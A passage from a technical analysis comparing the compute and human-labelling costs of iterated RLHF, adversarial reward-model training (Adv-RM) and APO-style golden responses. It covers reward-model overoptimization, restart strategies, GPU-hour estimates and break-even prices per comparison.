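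Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, but it lengthens reward-model training each round. Over four rounds, the reward models train on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 comparisons, a total of 10,000 instead of the 4,000 needed if each used only the latest. This adds only modestly to the total computation if policy training accounts for most of it, as it does in Bukharin and colleagues' figures.

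Another option was to score responses with the reward models from all rounds and use the lowest score, a simple form of pessimism. By round four, with 160-million-parameter reward models, this came close to the results from keeping all the comparisons. It avoids longer reward-model training but requires scoring responses with every earlier reward model during policy training.

Restarting the policy from the SFT model was most reliable, but it discards the previous round's policy training. Continuing from the latest policy brought no useful saving, because an overoptimized policy was hard to recover, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Min-max games normally continue from the latest policy, so a developer who lets the policy overoptimize badly may also have to spend compute on a restart.

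The four-round process took about 35 hours on one A100 for each seed and configuration, and scoring the results with the gold reward model took about 18 more. The evaluation works out to roughly 160,000 responses, compared with 4,000 labelled comparisons used for training. Tracking quality that closely with human labellers would be too expensive.

### Computation or new labels

Each round of iterated RLHF needs another policy run, so using labels does not save computation. By Bukharin and colleagues' timings, three rounds would take about 672 GPU hours, the same as their figure for two-round Adv-RM. An attacker run takes as many GPU hours as a policy run, so the developer uses the same amount whether attacking the reward model or training intermediate policies whose responses people then judge.

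Two rounds of iterated RLHF would take 448 GPU hours, 224 fewer than Adv-RM. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, this would save $448. If the second round used 1,000 new comparisons, iterated RLHF would therefore be cheaper than Adv-RM if each comparison cost less than about 45 cents, which is probably too little for a careful human judgment of two long answers. For a policy that costs 100 times as much to train, the break-even price rises to about $45, and human labels would probably be cheaper than Adv-RM. Avoiding labelling costs therefore matters most for small models, unless larger models need many more labels.

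This calculation assumes that the two methods work equally well, which neither group tested. Its figure of 1,000 labels per round comes from an experiment with small models and consistent labels. Human labels are noisier, and if a quarter of them were wrong, a standard calculation for nearly tied responses suggests that developers would need about four times as many. Waiting for people to label each batch also slows training, as Cheng and colleagues point out.

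The two approaches can be combined with a moderate amount of extra labelling. Adv-RM adds about 1,000 pairs with unchecked labels, roughly the number that Wolf and colleagues labelled in a round. Having people check those pairs would remove the wrong labels without another policy run. It would not reveal errors that both of Adv-RM's reward models share, whereas comparisons of the policy's own responses could.

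### Golden responses are annotation too

Cheng and colleagues write that APO's reward model can adapt "without any additional annotation". This is true of the later rounds, because the same golden responses can be paired with new policy samples each time. But the golden responses must be collected first, and the paper acknowledges that this takes much more annotation effort than collecting comparisons. Cheng and colleagues avoided that effort by using GPT-4 to generate the responses.

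If writing a good answer takes as much work as making five comparisons, the 20,000 golden responses would take as much work as 100,000 comparisons. That would be enough for five rounds of iterated RLHF with 20,000 new labels each, or 100 rounds at Wolf and colleagues' rate of 1,000 per round.

The accuracy figures don't suggest that golden responses are worth so much more than comparisons. Increasing the human comparisons from 20,000 to 86,000 raised reward-model accuracy from 63.0% to 72.3%, or about 4.4 points per doubling. If the first doubling had the average effect, another 20,000 comparisons would have raised accuracy about as much as APO's golden responses did over three rounds (4.5 points). The test somewhat favours comparisons because its pairs come from the same dataset as the comparisons. Even so, human-written golden responses would probably have cost more for the same gain.

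Using a stronger model changes the cost of both golden responses and comparisons. A developer who can ask GPT-4 for golden responses can also ask it to compare the policy's samples, as Jia did with PbPO, and a verdict is much shorter than a full answer. APO's advantage is that it gets 12 training pairs from each golden response over three rounds, with no further requests to GPT-4. It is therefore economical when good answers already exist, for example in an archive of expert replies, and are still better than the policy's own.
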